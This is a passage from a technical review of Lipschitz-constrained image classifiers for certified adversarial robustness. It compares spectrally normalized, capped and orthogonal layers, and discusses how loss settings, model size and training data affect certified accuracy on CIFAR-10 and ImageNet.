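| 8 | Hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8 | 71 |
| 8 | Soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 | 292 |
| 8 | Spectral normalization | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2 | 103 |
| 16 | Spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 160 |

The last model matched the ordinary transformer only after training on four times as many tokens. The norms and bounds in this table use root-mean-square lengths, taking the maximum over token positions, so they are not comparable with the Euclidean bounds of image classifiers.

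The bounds grow so fast because they combine the worst case for how much each block stretches its input with the worst case for how large the activations become. In each block that applies two weight matrices with an activation function between them, a norm limit of 16 allows a stretch of up to 16·16/1.13, or about 227. The weighted average at the skip connection reduces this factor, but the reduced factors still multiply from block to block. The activations could in principle grow in the same way, and the bound on attention's sensitivity increases with the largest possible activations, so it becomes extremely large deep in the network.

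The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ had a largest activation of only 160, about a thousandth of the ordinary transformer's. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. It is strong evidence that the bound on the activations is loose, but it doesn't show how loose the Lipschitz bound is, because a network with small activations can still react sharply to a small change in its input. They did not estimate a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

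The low accuracy of the model with a bound of 10 could have two causes. Its true constant may be far below 10 because the product bound is loose, or predicting text may require a more sensitive function, since changing one word can change what comes next. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Either way, the models with higher accuracy had bounds that are useless for certification.

### What does slack cost?

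The certified radius is inversely proportional to the slack in the product bound. If the bound is 10 times the true Lipschitz constant, the radius is a tenth of what the true constant would give for the same margin.

A capped network can't escape this by producing larger scores, because its true constant also limits its margins. Suppose the network assigns two images to different classes and certifies them with radii r and r′. Let D be the distance between the images, L the product bound and s the slack. The difference between the two classes' scores is at least √2·L·r at the first image and at most −√2·L·r′ at the second, so between the images it has to change by at least √2·L·(r + r′). The true constant is L/s, so the difference can change by at most √2·(L/s)·D. Therefore

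r + r′ ≤ D/s.

With a slack of s, the two radii can add up to at most 1/s of the distance between the images. To certify both images at the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 0.141, that distance must therefore be at least 0.28·s. This is 2.8 for a slack of 10 and about 54 for a slack of 190, the value for ten random layers. A completely black and a completely white CIFAR-10 image are only 55.4 apart, so a network with that much slack could certify almost nothing at this radius.

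The two remedies are to compute a tighter bound after training or to enlarge the margins during training while the cap holds L fixed. The second is possible only if the layers become better aligned or their smaller singular values rise. The inequality then also limits the remaining slack. For example, if two images of different classes are 5 apart and both are certified at radius 0.141, the network's slack is at most 18.

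## How does certified accuracy compare with orthogonal layers?

The two studies that trained both kinds of layer in the same network date from 2019 and 2021. In both, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the standard radius of 36/255 was roughly 3 to 5 percentage points higher with orthogonal convolutions than with spectrally normalized ones. In the closest newer comparison, a penalized network came within 0.2 points of the best orthogonal one, but it also contained orthogonal layers.

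### The same network with different convolutions

The developers of BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterization) ran the 2019 test. A 3×3 BCOP convolution mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix and also applies four steps that each split the signal into two perpendicular parts and shift one of them by a pixel. None of these operations changes the signal's Euclidean norm, so the convolution is orthogonal.

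They compared BCOP with three kinds of capped convolution:

- **Spectral normalization** of the convolution itself, with ten rounds of power iteration each time the network runs.
- **Singular-value clipping**, following Sedghi and colleagues, with 50 rounds of clipping and cutting back the kernel after every 100 updates.
- **Reshaped-kernel orthogonalization (RKO)**, which turns the target of Parseval regularization, an orthogonal flattened kernel scaled down for overlapping patches, into a hard constraint.

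Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, trained the same network again and added an orthogonal convolution of their own. The Cayley transform takes any square matrix B, forms A = B − Bᵀ and computes

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

which is always orthogonal. Trockman and Kolter apply it to the small matrix at each frequency of the convolution's Fourier transform. With a single channel, A is just an imaginary number ia, and (1 − ia)/(1 + ia) has magnitude 1 because the numerator and the denominator are equally long.

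The table gives averages over five runs, as percentages of CIFAR-10 test images. The certified figures are for a radius of 36/255.

| Convolution | Type | Clean, 2019 | Certified, 2019 | Clean, 2021 | Certified, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | Capped | 67.5 | 53.6 | 71.7 | 55.7 |
| RKO | Capped | 70.0 | 55.8 | 74.5 | 57.5 |
| BCOP | Orthogonal | 72.4 | 58.7 | 75.1 | 58.3 |
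| Cayley | Orthogonal | – | – | 75.3 | 59.2 |

The advantage of orthogonal layers is real, since results varied by only about half a point between runs, but its size depends on the training recipe. BCOP's lead over spectral normalization fell from 5.1 points in 2019 to 2.6 in 2021, mostly because the spectrally normalized network did better under the newer recipe.

Clipping did no better than dividing by the norm (spectral normalization), even though it leaves the small singular values unchanged. In 2019 it also certified 53.6% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, at the much larger radius of 1.58, it certified only 38.0%, compared with 53.8% for spectral normalization and 56.7% for BCOP.

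Orthogonal networks certify more images mostly because they classify more images correctly. In 2021, the Cayley network certified 78.5% of the images it classified correctly, and the spectrally normalized network certified 77.7%. If the spectrally normalized network had matched Cayley's clean accuracy and kept its 77.7% rate, it would have certified 58.5% of all images, closing about four fifths of the gap. The same calculation for BCOP in 2019 closes about three quarters of the gap. These estimates are rough because training can trade clean accuracy for larger margins. When Trockman and Kolter lowered the Cayley network's Lipschitz limit from 1 to 0.85, clean accuracy fell by a point and certified accuracy rose to 60.0%.

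The product bound was also much tighter than it is for random capped layers. Trockman and Kolter searched for inputs where each network is steep and found local Lipschitz constants of about 0.74 for Cayley, 0.72 for spectral normalization and 0.67 for RKO. Since the product bound was 1, this suggests that it exceeded the spectrally normalized network's true Lipschitz constant by a factor of at most about 1.4, compared with about 190 for ten random capped layers.

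This result may not generalize to deep capped networks. The network was shallow, and Trockman and Kolter suggest that orthogonal convolutions may show their true advantage only in deeper networks than the ones they studied. The methods also differed only in their convolutions. The dense layers were orthogonal in every version, including the one with spectral normalization, so the experiment did not test a network made entirely of spectrally normalized layers.

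A higher certified accuracy also doesn't prove that a network is more robust. The RKO network withstood a standard set of strong attacks on 66.1% of the images, slightly more than the Cayley network's 65.1%. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the true figure is between 57.5% and 66.1% for RKO and between 59.2% and 65.1% for Cayley. Either network could be more robust, although Cayley has the higher guaranteed minimum.

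### Seven layer types with equal training time

By 2024 there were many more layer types, but the papers that proposed them had used different networks, losses and amounts of compute. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues therefore trained seven of them under the same conditions. Every network had the same basic architecture, MaxMin activations and the same loss, and each training run lasted 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU. They tried four network sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and searched 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each setting.

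Four of the seven types are orthogonal, namely BCOP, Cayley, SOC and LOT. SOC computes the series x + Ax + A²x/2 + … for a convolution A with Aᵀ = −A. LOT replaces each frequency's matrix V with V(VᵀV)^(−1/2), which sets its singular values to 1.

The other three, AOL, CPL and SLL, only cap the layer's Lipschitz constant at 1. CPL computes

x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is usually ReLU. The slopes of σ lie between 0 and 1, so the matrix of derivatives is I minus twice a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are also between 0 and 1. Its own eigenvalues are therefore between −1 and 1, which gives the cap. Directions that W maps to zero pass through at full length, so a CPL layer does not shrink everything in the way that a spectrally normalized random matrix does. SLL has the same form but uses the rescaling from AOL in place of the norm.

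The table gives certified robust accuracy at 36/255 after 24 hours of training, for whichever network size did best. Imagenette is a small dataset of larger photographs.

| Layer | Type | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | Orthogonal | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | Capped | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | Orthogonal | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
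| SLL | Capped | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | Capped | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | Orthogonal | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | Orthogonal | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

Whether a layer is orthogonal hardly predicts its place in this ranking. On CIFAR-10, the four orthogonal types average 63.4% and the three capped types average 63.2%. An orthogonal layer ranks first on three of the datasets, but the two lowest-ranked layers on CIFAR-10 are also orthogonal.

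Prach and colleagues think the starting point of training matters more. SOC, CPL and SLL, which generally did best, have a built-in skip connection because each adds something to its input or subtracts something from it. AOL and LOT have no skip connection but start out as the identity, and they generally did better than BCOP and Cayley, which have neither feature.

Prach and colleagues also looked for signs of vanishing gradients in the three capped types and found none. This is good evidence that a cap does not have to harm training. It is weaker evidence about spectral normalization, because all three types had either a skip connection or an identity initialization, and a spectrally normalized layer with ordinary random weights has neither.

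The methods differ more clearly in speed and memory use than in accuracy. During training, CPL was only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution and SOC took about three times as long. BCOP, Cayley and LOT were much slower, and their memory use grew so quickly with the number of channels that the largest LOT network did not fit into 80 GB. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, SOC when there is plenty of compute, and AOL or BCOP, which add no computation after training, when prediction speed matters most.

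A time limit favors layers that train quickly, but SOC and LOT did well despite being relatively slow, so the limit did not decide the ranking. It did affect which network size worked best, as large networks completed fewer passes through the data in 24 hours and usually did worse than medium ones.

*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025), which compares six layer types over 121 cases, also ranks orthogonal layers in the middle. Their average rank for certified accuracy was about 3.4 at radii from 36/255 to 1, significantly better than two of the other types and significantly worse than two. The Sandwich layer was best for clean accuracy. It limits two matrices and the activation between them jointly, without requiring either matrix to be orthogonal.

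### Current results on CIFAR-10

Two newer orthogonal networks, BRONet and LipNeXt, have since raised the highest figures.

BRONet comes from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Its BRO layers use the matrix

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

which reverses every signal that is a combination of V's columns and leaves signals perpendicular to them unchanged. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W sends (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and (1, −1) to itself. Such a reflection preserves lengths whatever numbers V contains. V has fewer columns than rows, usually half as many, so the matrix to invert is small. For convolutions, Lai and colleagues apply the formula at each frequency, as in a Cayley layer.

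LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, updates its orthogonal matrices directly instead of deriving them from unconstrained ones. Each training step replaces an orthogonal matrix X with X·exp(Δ), where Δ is small and Δᵀ = −Δ. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, so X remains orthogonal. Because Δ is small, a few terms of the exponential series approximate exp(Δ) well enough, and once per pass through the data a singular value decomposition removes the accumulated error.

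LipNeXt also has no convolutions. It combines information from neighboring pixels by shifting some of the channels by one pixel and mixing channels with orthogonal matrices. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem about convolutions that act on one channel at a time. If the kernel is small compared with the image, such a convolution preserves lengths only if it has a single nonzero weight of 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with a change of sign. For example, a one-dimensional kernel (a, b, c) that preserves lengths must be perpendicular to shifted copies of itself. A shift by two gives ac = 0 and a shift by one gives ab + bc = 0, so at most one of the three weights is nonzero.

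The table gives percentages of CIFAR-10 test images for networks trained without extra data.

| Network | How it limits its main layers | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | Orthogonal | 21M | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC-20 | Orthogonal | 27M | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL Large | Capped | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LOT-20 | Orthogonal | 18M | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
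| CPL XL | Capped | 236M | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| SLL X-Large | Capped | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | Penalized | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | Orthogonal | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | Orthogonal | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |

At 36/255, LipNeXt leads and the penalized LiResNet is 1.4 points behind. Both used the EMMA loss and similar training recipes, but LipNeXt also has a different activation, a different way of combining pixels and many more layers, so the gap can't be attributed to orthogonality alone.

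The ranking changes with the radius, so a single radius isn't enough to compare the networks. LiResNet is 5.8 points ahead of AOL at 36/255, almost level with it at 72/255 and 6.1 points behind at 108/255, where AOL certifies more images than any other network in the table. However, AOL's clean accuracy is only 71.6%. It certifies about 68% of its correct answers at 108/255, compared with 53% for LiResNet, because training gave it larger margins on fewer images.

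Most of these networks also differ in size, loss and training time, because each result comes from the paper that proposed the method. LiResNet and BRONet are easier to compare, because Lai and colleagues retrained LiResNet in their own setting and averaged three runs. Without BRONet's new loss, the two are nearly equal. BRONet certifies 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and LiResNet 69.8%, and both certify 40.2% on CIFAR-100.

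On Tiny-ImageNet, the comparison depends on which LiResNet result is used. Hu and colleagues list LiResNet at 26.2%, BRONet at 29.0% and the small LipNeXt at 32.0%. But an earlier version of LiResNet reached 30.3% in its developers' 2023 experiments. Compared with that result, LipNeXt leads by 1.7 points instead of 5.8, and BRONet falls behind LiResNet.

### What is inside the penalized network?

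Lai and colleagues also ran the most controlled recent comparison of a penalty with orthogonal convolutions. They started from LiResNet, replaced only the convolutions in its backbone (the stack of equally wide layers that makes up most of the network), and trained every version with the same loss and the same extra images from a generative model. The table gives certified robust accuracy.

| Backbone | Type | Backbone layers | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 | CIFAR-100, 108/255 |
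|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | Orthogonal | 2 | 76.4 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 26.3 |
| Cholesky | Orthogonal | 6 | 76.6 | 53.3 | 47.4 | 26.9 |
| SLL | Capped | 12 | 76.8 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 27.0 |
| Cayley | Orthogonal | 6 | 77.7 | 54.3 | 48.7 | 27.5 |
| Penalized | Penalized | 12 | 78.1 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 27.6 |
| SOC | Orthogonal | 12 | 78.2 | 54.1 | 48.9 | 27.8 |
| BRO | Orthogonal | 12 | 78.3 | 54.5 | 49.1 | 27.2 |

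(Cholesky is an orthogonal layer named after the matrix decomposition it uses.)

At a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, BRO leads the penalized backbone by 0.2 points, or 20 of the 10,000 test images. A certified accuracy of 78% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the two are effectively tied. On CIFAR-100 at the largest radius, the penalized backbone leads by 0.4 points.

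Here, the choice among orthogonal layers matters more than the choice between orthogonality and a penalty, partly because of memory. LOT, Cholesky and Cayley need so much memory that Lai and colleagues had to use fewer backbone layers. Cayley came within 0.4 points of the penalized backbone with half as many layers, and might do better at equal depth. The test therefore compares networks that fit on the same hardware, which helps someone choose a method but doesn't isolate the effect of orthogonality.

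The test also doesn't show that a penalty can replace orthogonal layers throughout a network, because it compares two hybrid networks that differ only in the middle. In every version, including the penalized one, the backbone feeds into a downsampling step with a constant of at most 1 and then eight orthogonal dense layers. BRONet's first layer is a penalized convolution, because Lai and colleagues found that more flexible control of the norm helps in the early layers.

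The backbone's residual structure probably helps the penalty too. Each LiResNet block computes x + Conv(x), so its singular values are already close to 1 when the convolution is small, and the penalty only has to keep them there. If the convolution has a norm of 0.1, the block's singular values lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the product bound for twelve blocks is at most 1.1¹², or about 3.1. For a signal that the blocks neither stretch nor shrink on average, the bound is therefore only about three times the actual amplification. For twelve spectrally normalized layers with random weights, it would be about 4,000 times the typical amplification, even before the effect of the activations.

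Hard caps can also lead to nearly orthogonal layers. According to Hu and colleagues, this happens to CPL and SLL layers by the end of training, as it does to AOL layers. If so, many comparisons between capped and orthogonal networks are between nearly orthogonal and exactly orthogonal layers, and the differences should be small.

Differences this small are also meaningful only if every bound is correct. LiResNet's power iteration is one weak point, and the approximations in SOC and LOT are others. Lai and colleagues report that SOC can exceed a constant of 1 because it cuts off its series, and that LOT's iteration can fail to produce an orthogonal layer when the weights are badly conditioned, even in 64-bit arithmetic. BRO needs no such approximation.

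### The missing baseline

None of these recent image benchmarks includes plain spectral normalization, which simply divides each convolution by its norm. Prach and colleagues left it out of their seven methods, and neither Lai and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues list a network that uses it. The most recent direct figure here is the 55.7% that Trockman and Kolter measured on a small network in 2021.

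One can't attribute the 15.5-point gap between that figure and LipNeXt's 71.2% to orthogonality, because LipNeXt also beats another orthogonal network, the 2021 Cayley network, by 12 points (71.2% to 59.2%). A fair test would put spectral normalization into the LiResNet backbone, with the same skip connections, loss and data as the other layers. The nearest substitutes for that test are CPL, which divides by a squared norm from power iteration, and the penalized backbone. Both do well, but that may be because they also have skip connections.

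### ImageNet

Orthogonal networks have a larger lead on ImageNet, a harder task with 1,000 classes. The table gives Hu and colleagues' figures for training without generated images. The times are for one pass through the data on eight H100 graphics processors.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | 45.6 | 35.0 | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86M | 49.3 | 37.6 | 10.5 |
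| LipNeXt | 1B | 55.9 | 40.3 | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0 | 41.2 | 17.8 |

BRONet's 2.6-point lead over LiResNet overstates what its orthogonal layers contribute, because the lead is about 1.1 to 1.3 points when both networks use the same loss. Lai and colleagues trained a larger LiResNet, with 98 million parameters, that reached 35.3% certified accuracy, and a BRONet without the new loss that reached 36.4%. When they added generated images and used the new loss for both networks, LiResNet reached 39.4% and BRONet 40.7%.

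That difference is too large to be chance variation in a test set of 50,000 images, but it doesn't isolate the effect of orthogonality. For ImageNet, Lai and colleagues also replaced the learned downsampling layer with a pooling step that preserves the signal's norm. Of the fifteen convolutions before that step in BRONet, eight are orthogonal and the other seven are penalized.

The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 6.2 points higher than LiResNet's, but LipNeXt has about forty times as many parameters. At a radius of 1, for which Hu and colleagues trained separate networks, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% and LiResNet 14.2%. Exactly orthogonal networks can therefore grow this large and benefit from it, but Hu and colleagues did not train a penalized network of comparable size, so their results don't show how one would perform. Orthogonal networks also need not be slow to train,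 since the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes less time per pass than BRONet, which is less than a tenth of its size.

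## How much of the difference comes from the loss, model size and data?

The leading orthogonal networks differ from older capped ones in their layers, but also in their loss, model size and training data. Changing any one of those last three can affect certified robust accuracy more than switching between capped and orthogonal layers usually does.

### A limit on slope does not limit the boundary

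Norm-limited networks can draw boundaries between classes as complicated as those of unconstrained networks, so an inability to do so doesn't explain their modest accuracy in classification. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number leaves the highest score highest, so any network with a finite Lipschitz constant has a counterpart with a constant of at most 1 that gives the same answer to every input. In a ReLU or MaxMin network, rescaling the layers gives a counterpart in which every layer's norm is within the cap.

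Béthune, Boissin and colleagues made this argument in *Pay attention to your loss* (2022) and proved a stronger theorem for two classes. If the two classes' regions don't touch, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 is positive on one region and negative on the other, and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. One such function is the signed distance to a boundary drawn between the regions. Moving the input by d can't change its distance to the boundary by more than d, so the constant is 1. The certified radius is also exact, because the size of the score is the distance to the nearest input with a different answer.

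A network with a constant of 1 can therefore separate two classes without error if there is a gap between them. Béthune and colleagues prove this for networks that limit the absolute weights in each row, and the scaling argument extends it to capped operator norms. They also trained a norm-limited network on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which it can only memorize, and it reached 99.96% accuracy on the training images.

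Scaling down an ordinary network's scores does not make it more robust. The theorem describes which decision boundaries a network can represent, but whether training finds a good one depends on the loss, which changes with the size of the scores as well as their order.

### How the loss can sacrifice correct answers

Suppose a classifier's score f is positive for class A and negative for class B, and f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In the training set, 90% of the examples are copies of one image from class A, and the other 10% are copies of one image from class B, at a distance of 0.4 from the first. Scores of 0.2 for the first image and −0.2 for the second would classify every example correctly.

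Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is log(1 + e^(−f)) for class A and log(1 + e^f) for class B. The network with the lowest average loss has f = 2.24 on the first image and 1.84 on the second, so it gets all of class B wrong. The limit allows the two scores to differ by only 0.4, and a high score on the common image lowers the average loss more than a high score on the rare one raises it.

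Multiplying f by 16 inside the loss changes the solution to 0.27 and −0.13, and both answers are now correct. The multiplier changes only the loss, so the network's limit is still 1. Any multiplier above about 7.1 is enough to make both answers correct.

Béthune and colleagues found the same effect in a toy problem where each class had a large cluster and a small one. With a low multiplier, the network treated the small clusters as noise. They attribute the poor accuracy of norm-limited networks in earlier work partly to the default multiplier of 1. After adjusting the loss, they reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, without skip connections or batch normalization.

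With a very small multiplier, by contrast, cross-entropy is almost linear, so training maximizes the average certified radius, counting the radius of a wrong answer as negative. Béthune and colleagues proved that a classifier that maximizes this average can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the classes don't overlap.

### Offset and temperature

Prach and Lampert's loss for AOL networks controls this trade-off with two numbers. The offset u is the lead that the loss demands for the correct class, and the temperature t divides the scores. For an image of class y with scores sᵢ, the loss is

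t·log(1 + Σ exp((sᵢ − s_y + u)/t)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. An offset of √2·r asks for a certified radius of r when the Lipschitz limit is 1. With a low temperature, the loss is close to zero once the margin is comfortably above u, and rises by about one unit for each unit by which the margin falls short. With a high temperature, it keeps rewarding larger margins well beyond the offset.

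Lowering the temperature acts on the loss like raising the Lipschitz limit. If the scores s have a limit of L, the divided scores z = s/t have a limit of L/t, and the loss becomes

t·log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y + u/t)).

The t in front only rescales the loss, so training with a limit of 1 and a temperature of 1/4 is the same problem as training with a limit of 4, a temperature of 1 and an offset four times as large. The certified radius is also the same. A network with a nominal limit of 1 can therefore be trained as if its limit were much higher.

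Prach (2025), in *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks*, reports how much these settings can change the results of a small AOL network on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentages of test images. Because u/t is 4√2 in every row, the rows are equivalent to training with one fixed loss and different Lipschitz limits.

| Radius requested by the offset | Temperature | Equivalent limit | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
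|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 1/4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

The layers are the same throughout, but certified accuracy at 108/255 ranges from 3.3% to 47.9%. No setting is best at every radius.

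This can explain why AOL has low clean accuracy but leads at 108/255 in the CIFAR-10 benchmarks. Those results came from the settings in the third row. With the settings in the second row, the small AOL network gets almost the same results as the much larger CPL network in that comparison.

A direct test supports this explanation. Prach trained AOL, CPL and SOC networks with the same loss, using an offset of about 0.4 and a temperature of 1/4. AOL no longer led at large radii. At a radius of 108/255, it certified 34.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images, while CPL certified 35.2% and SOC 36.0%.

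### Choosing the limit by calibration

If the limit and the temperature are interchangeable in training, there is no special reason to set the limit to 1. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the limit during training to calibrate the network, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are correct.

The usual way to calibrate a finished network is to divide its scores by the number T that minimizes cross-entropy on held-out images. A T above 1 means that the network was overconfident. LiST computes T after every pass through the training data and then updates the limit:

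L ← L/T.

The limit halves if T is 2 and doubles if T is 0.5. The process stops when the limit settles, with T close to 1. The held-out images are then added to the training set, and training continues for another 100 passes with the limit fixed. On CIFAR-10, starting limits from 0.01 to 10 all led to final limits within 3% of each other.

In an illustrative experiment with fixed limits, the best-calibrated network had a limit of about 32. Rescaling a network trained with a limit of 1 wouldn't reveal this value, because the best multiplier for its scores was only about 1.85. Rescaling after training changes the network's confidence but not its answers, whereas a higher limit during training lets it learn a different function.

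The table gives Chiron and colleagues' averages over three runs on CIFAR-10. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The attacks are a standard, strong set.

| Limit | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy under attacks of size 0.5 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 | 13.5 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 3.2 |
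| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 | 1.6 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 | 5.5 |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6 | 34.5 | 43.3 | 0.8 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9 | 63.1 | 53.0 | 1.2 |

The margin needed for a certificate helps explain the column for 36/255. For a limit L, this margin is √2·L·0.141, which is 0.2 for a limit of 1, 0.8 for 4, 6.4 for 32 and about 26 for 128. Cross-entropy barely falls as the margin grows from 6 to 26, so with a limit of 128 training stops far short of the required margin. With a limit of 1, the required margin is small, but the loss is still high at that point, and training keeps increasing scores at the expense of correct answers.

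The network with a limit of 128 is more robust than its certificates suggest. It withstood attacks of size 0.5 on 32.8% of the images but was certified against attacks of size 0.141 on only 0.8%. Its actual slope near many of the images must be far below the limit.

Calibration is therefore a sensible way to choose a limit when the probabilities matter, but it doesn't maximize certified accuracy. Without an offset, LiST reached a limit of about 34.7 and certified barely half as many images as the network with a fixed limit of 4. Even the 34.5% is uncertain, because Chiron and colleagues list 25.8% for the same setting in a separate experiment, a gap much larger than the 1.8 points of variation they report between runs. With an offset of 3, LiST did slightly better than any fixed limit in the table.

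The experiment shows how much an unsuitable limit could distort a comparison between capped and orthogonal layers, but it doesn't make that comparison, because all these networks use orthogonal convolutions and a spectrally normalized final layer. Each of the 18 layers on the main path is multiplied by L^(1/18), where L is the limit. For the final limit of 34.7, this factor is about 1.22.

### Why robust classifiers need more data

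A more expressive activation helps little in practice. Prach replaced MaxMin with the learned zigzag activation in nine combinations of layer and dataset. Certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose in seven of them, but never by more than 0.9 percentage points. Prach concluded that something else was limiting these networks, and identified the amount of training data as a main factor.

A theorem in the same thesis shows why robustness can require far more data than accuracy. Each input has many coordinates that are either 1 or −1, and the correct label is an arbitrary function of them. One further coordinate is δ for one class and −δ for the other, where δ is tiny. An ordinary classifier can label every input correctly using only the sign of this last coordinate. A robust classifier can't use it, because a change of size δ erases it, so it has to learn the arbitrary function from the large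 coordinates.

With n training examples, Prach chooses enough large coordinates to allow at least 64n combinations. The training set then covers at most one combination in 64. Averaged over all possible functions, no learning method can do better than guessing on the rest, so its robust accuracy is below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

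Prach found a milder version of the same problem in photographs. On CIFAR-10, an accurate classifier can be trained using only directions in which the images barely vary, and small changes to an image can wipe out the information in those directions. Prach also found that norm-limited networks can fit the training images robustly, so the difficulty is in classifying new images robustly.

According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found in 2025 that each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. If that rate applied to the older comparisons, BCOP's 2.6-point lead over spectral normalization in 2021 would match the gain from about 43% more training images, and the 0.2-point lead of BRO layers over a penalized backbone would match the gain from about 3% more.

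Training images from a generative model can partly substitute for new photographs. Brau and colleagues report that generated images added up to 8 points of certified accuracy in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2024). In Hu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, generated images raised the certified accuracy of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 36/255, and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255.

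The loss and the amount of data can also interact. When Chiron and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 training set from 50,000 images to 10,000, LiST's certified accuracy rose from 25.8% to 37.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.4%. The calibrated limit also fell, from 34.7 to 15.7, which moved the network towards larger radii, so the gain doesn't mean that less data makes a network more robust in general. Measuring the effect of data alone would require retuning the loss for the same radius at each training-set size.

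### When does a larger network help?

On ImageNet, accuracy has kept rising as networks get wider. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 of the 1,000 classes and measured certified accuracy at a radius of 1. With 32 layers, certified accuracy rose from 22.9% at a width of 1,024 to 26.2% at 2,048 and 30.0% at 4,096. Clean accuracy rose too, from 40.5% to 51.7%. Extra depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, increasing the depth from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 layers reached only 26.8%. Among networks with a billion parameters, the one with 32 layers did best.

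The results on CIFAR-10 are more mixed. Without generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters had these effects:

| Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

The larger network had higher certified accuracy at the smallest radius and lower at the largest. When Hu and colleagues made the network larger still, clean accuracy kept improving but certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less so on new ones. Adding generated images reversed the decline. A network with 512 million parameters then certified 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255, more than the 256-million-parameter version at both radii.

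Size could also explain much of LipNeXt's 8.2-point lead over the far smaller, penalized LiResNet on ImageNet at a radius of 1. In the 400-class experiment, quadrupling the width, which multiplies the number of parameters by about 16, added 7.1 points with the same type of layer. The two tasks differ, so this comparison is only rough.

### Which comparisons survive?

The advantage of orthogonal convolutions over spectrally normalized ones is the best supported difference. The 2019 and 2021 experiments used the same network and data within each comparison, so neither model size nor data explains the gap of roughly 3 to 5 points.

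The loss could explain some of the difference, because a temperature that suits one type of layer may not suit another. If a capped network can't use its full slope, its scores are smaller, and it may need a lower temperature to reach the same clean accuracy. Most of the gap in those experiments came from clean accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation. But Trockman and Kolter measured almost equal slopes for spectral normalization and Cayley layers, which makes it less likely. Tuning the temperature separately for each type of layer would settle the question for these small networks.

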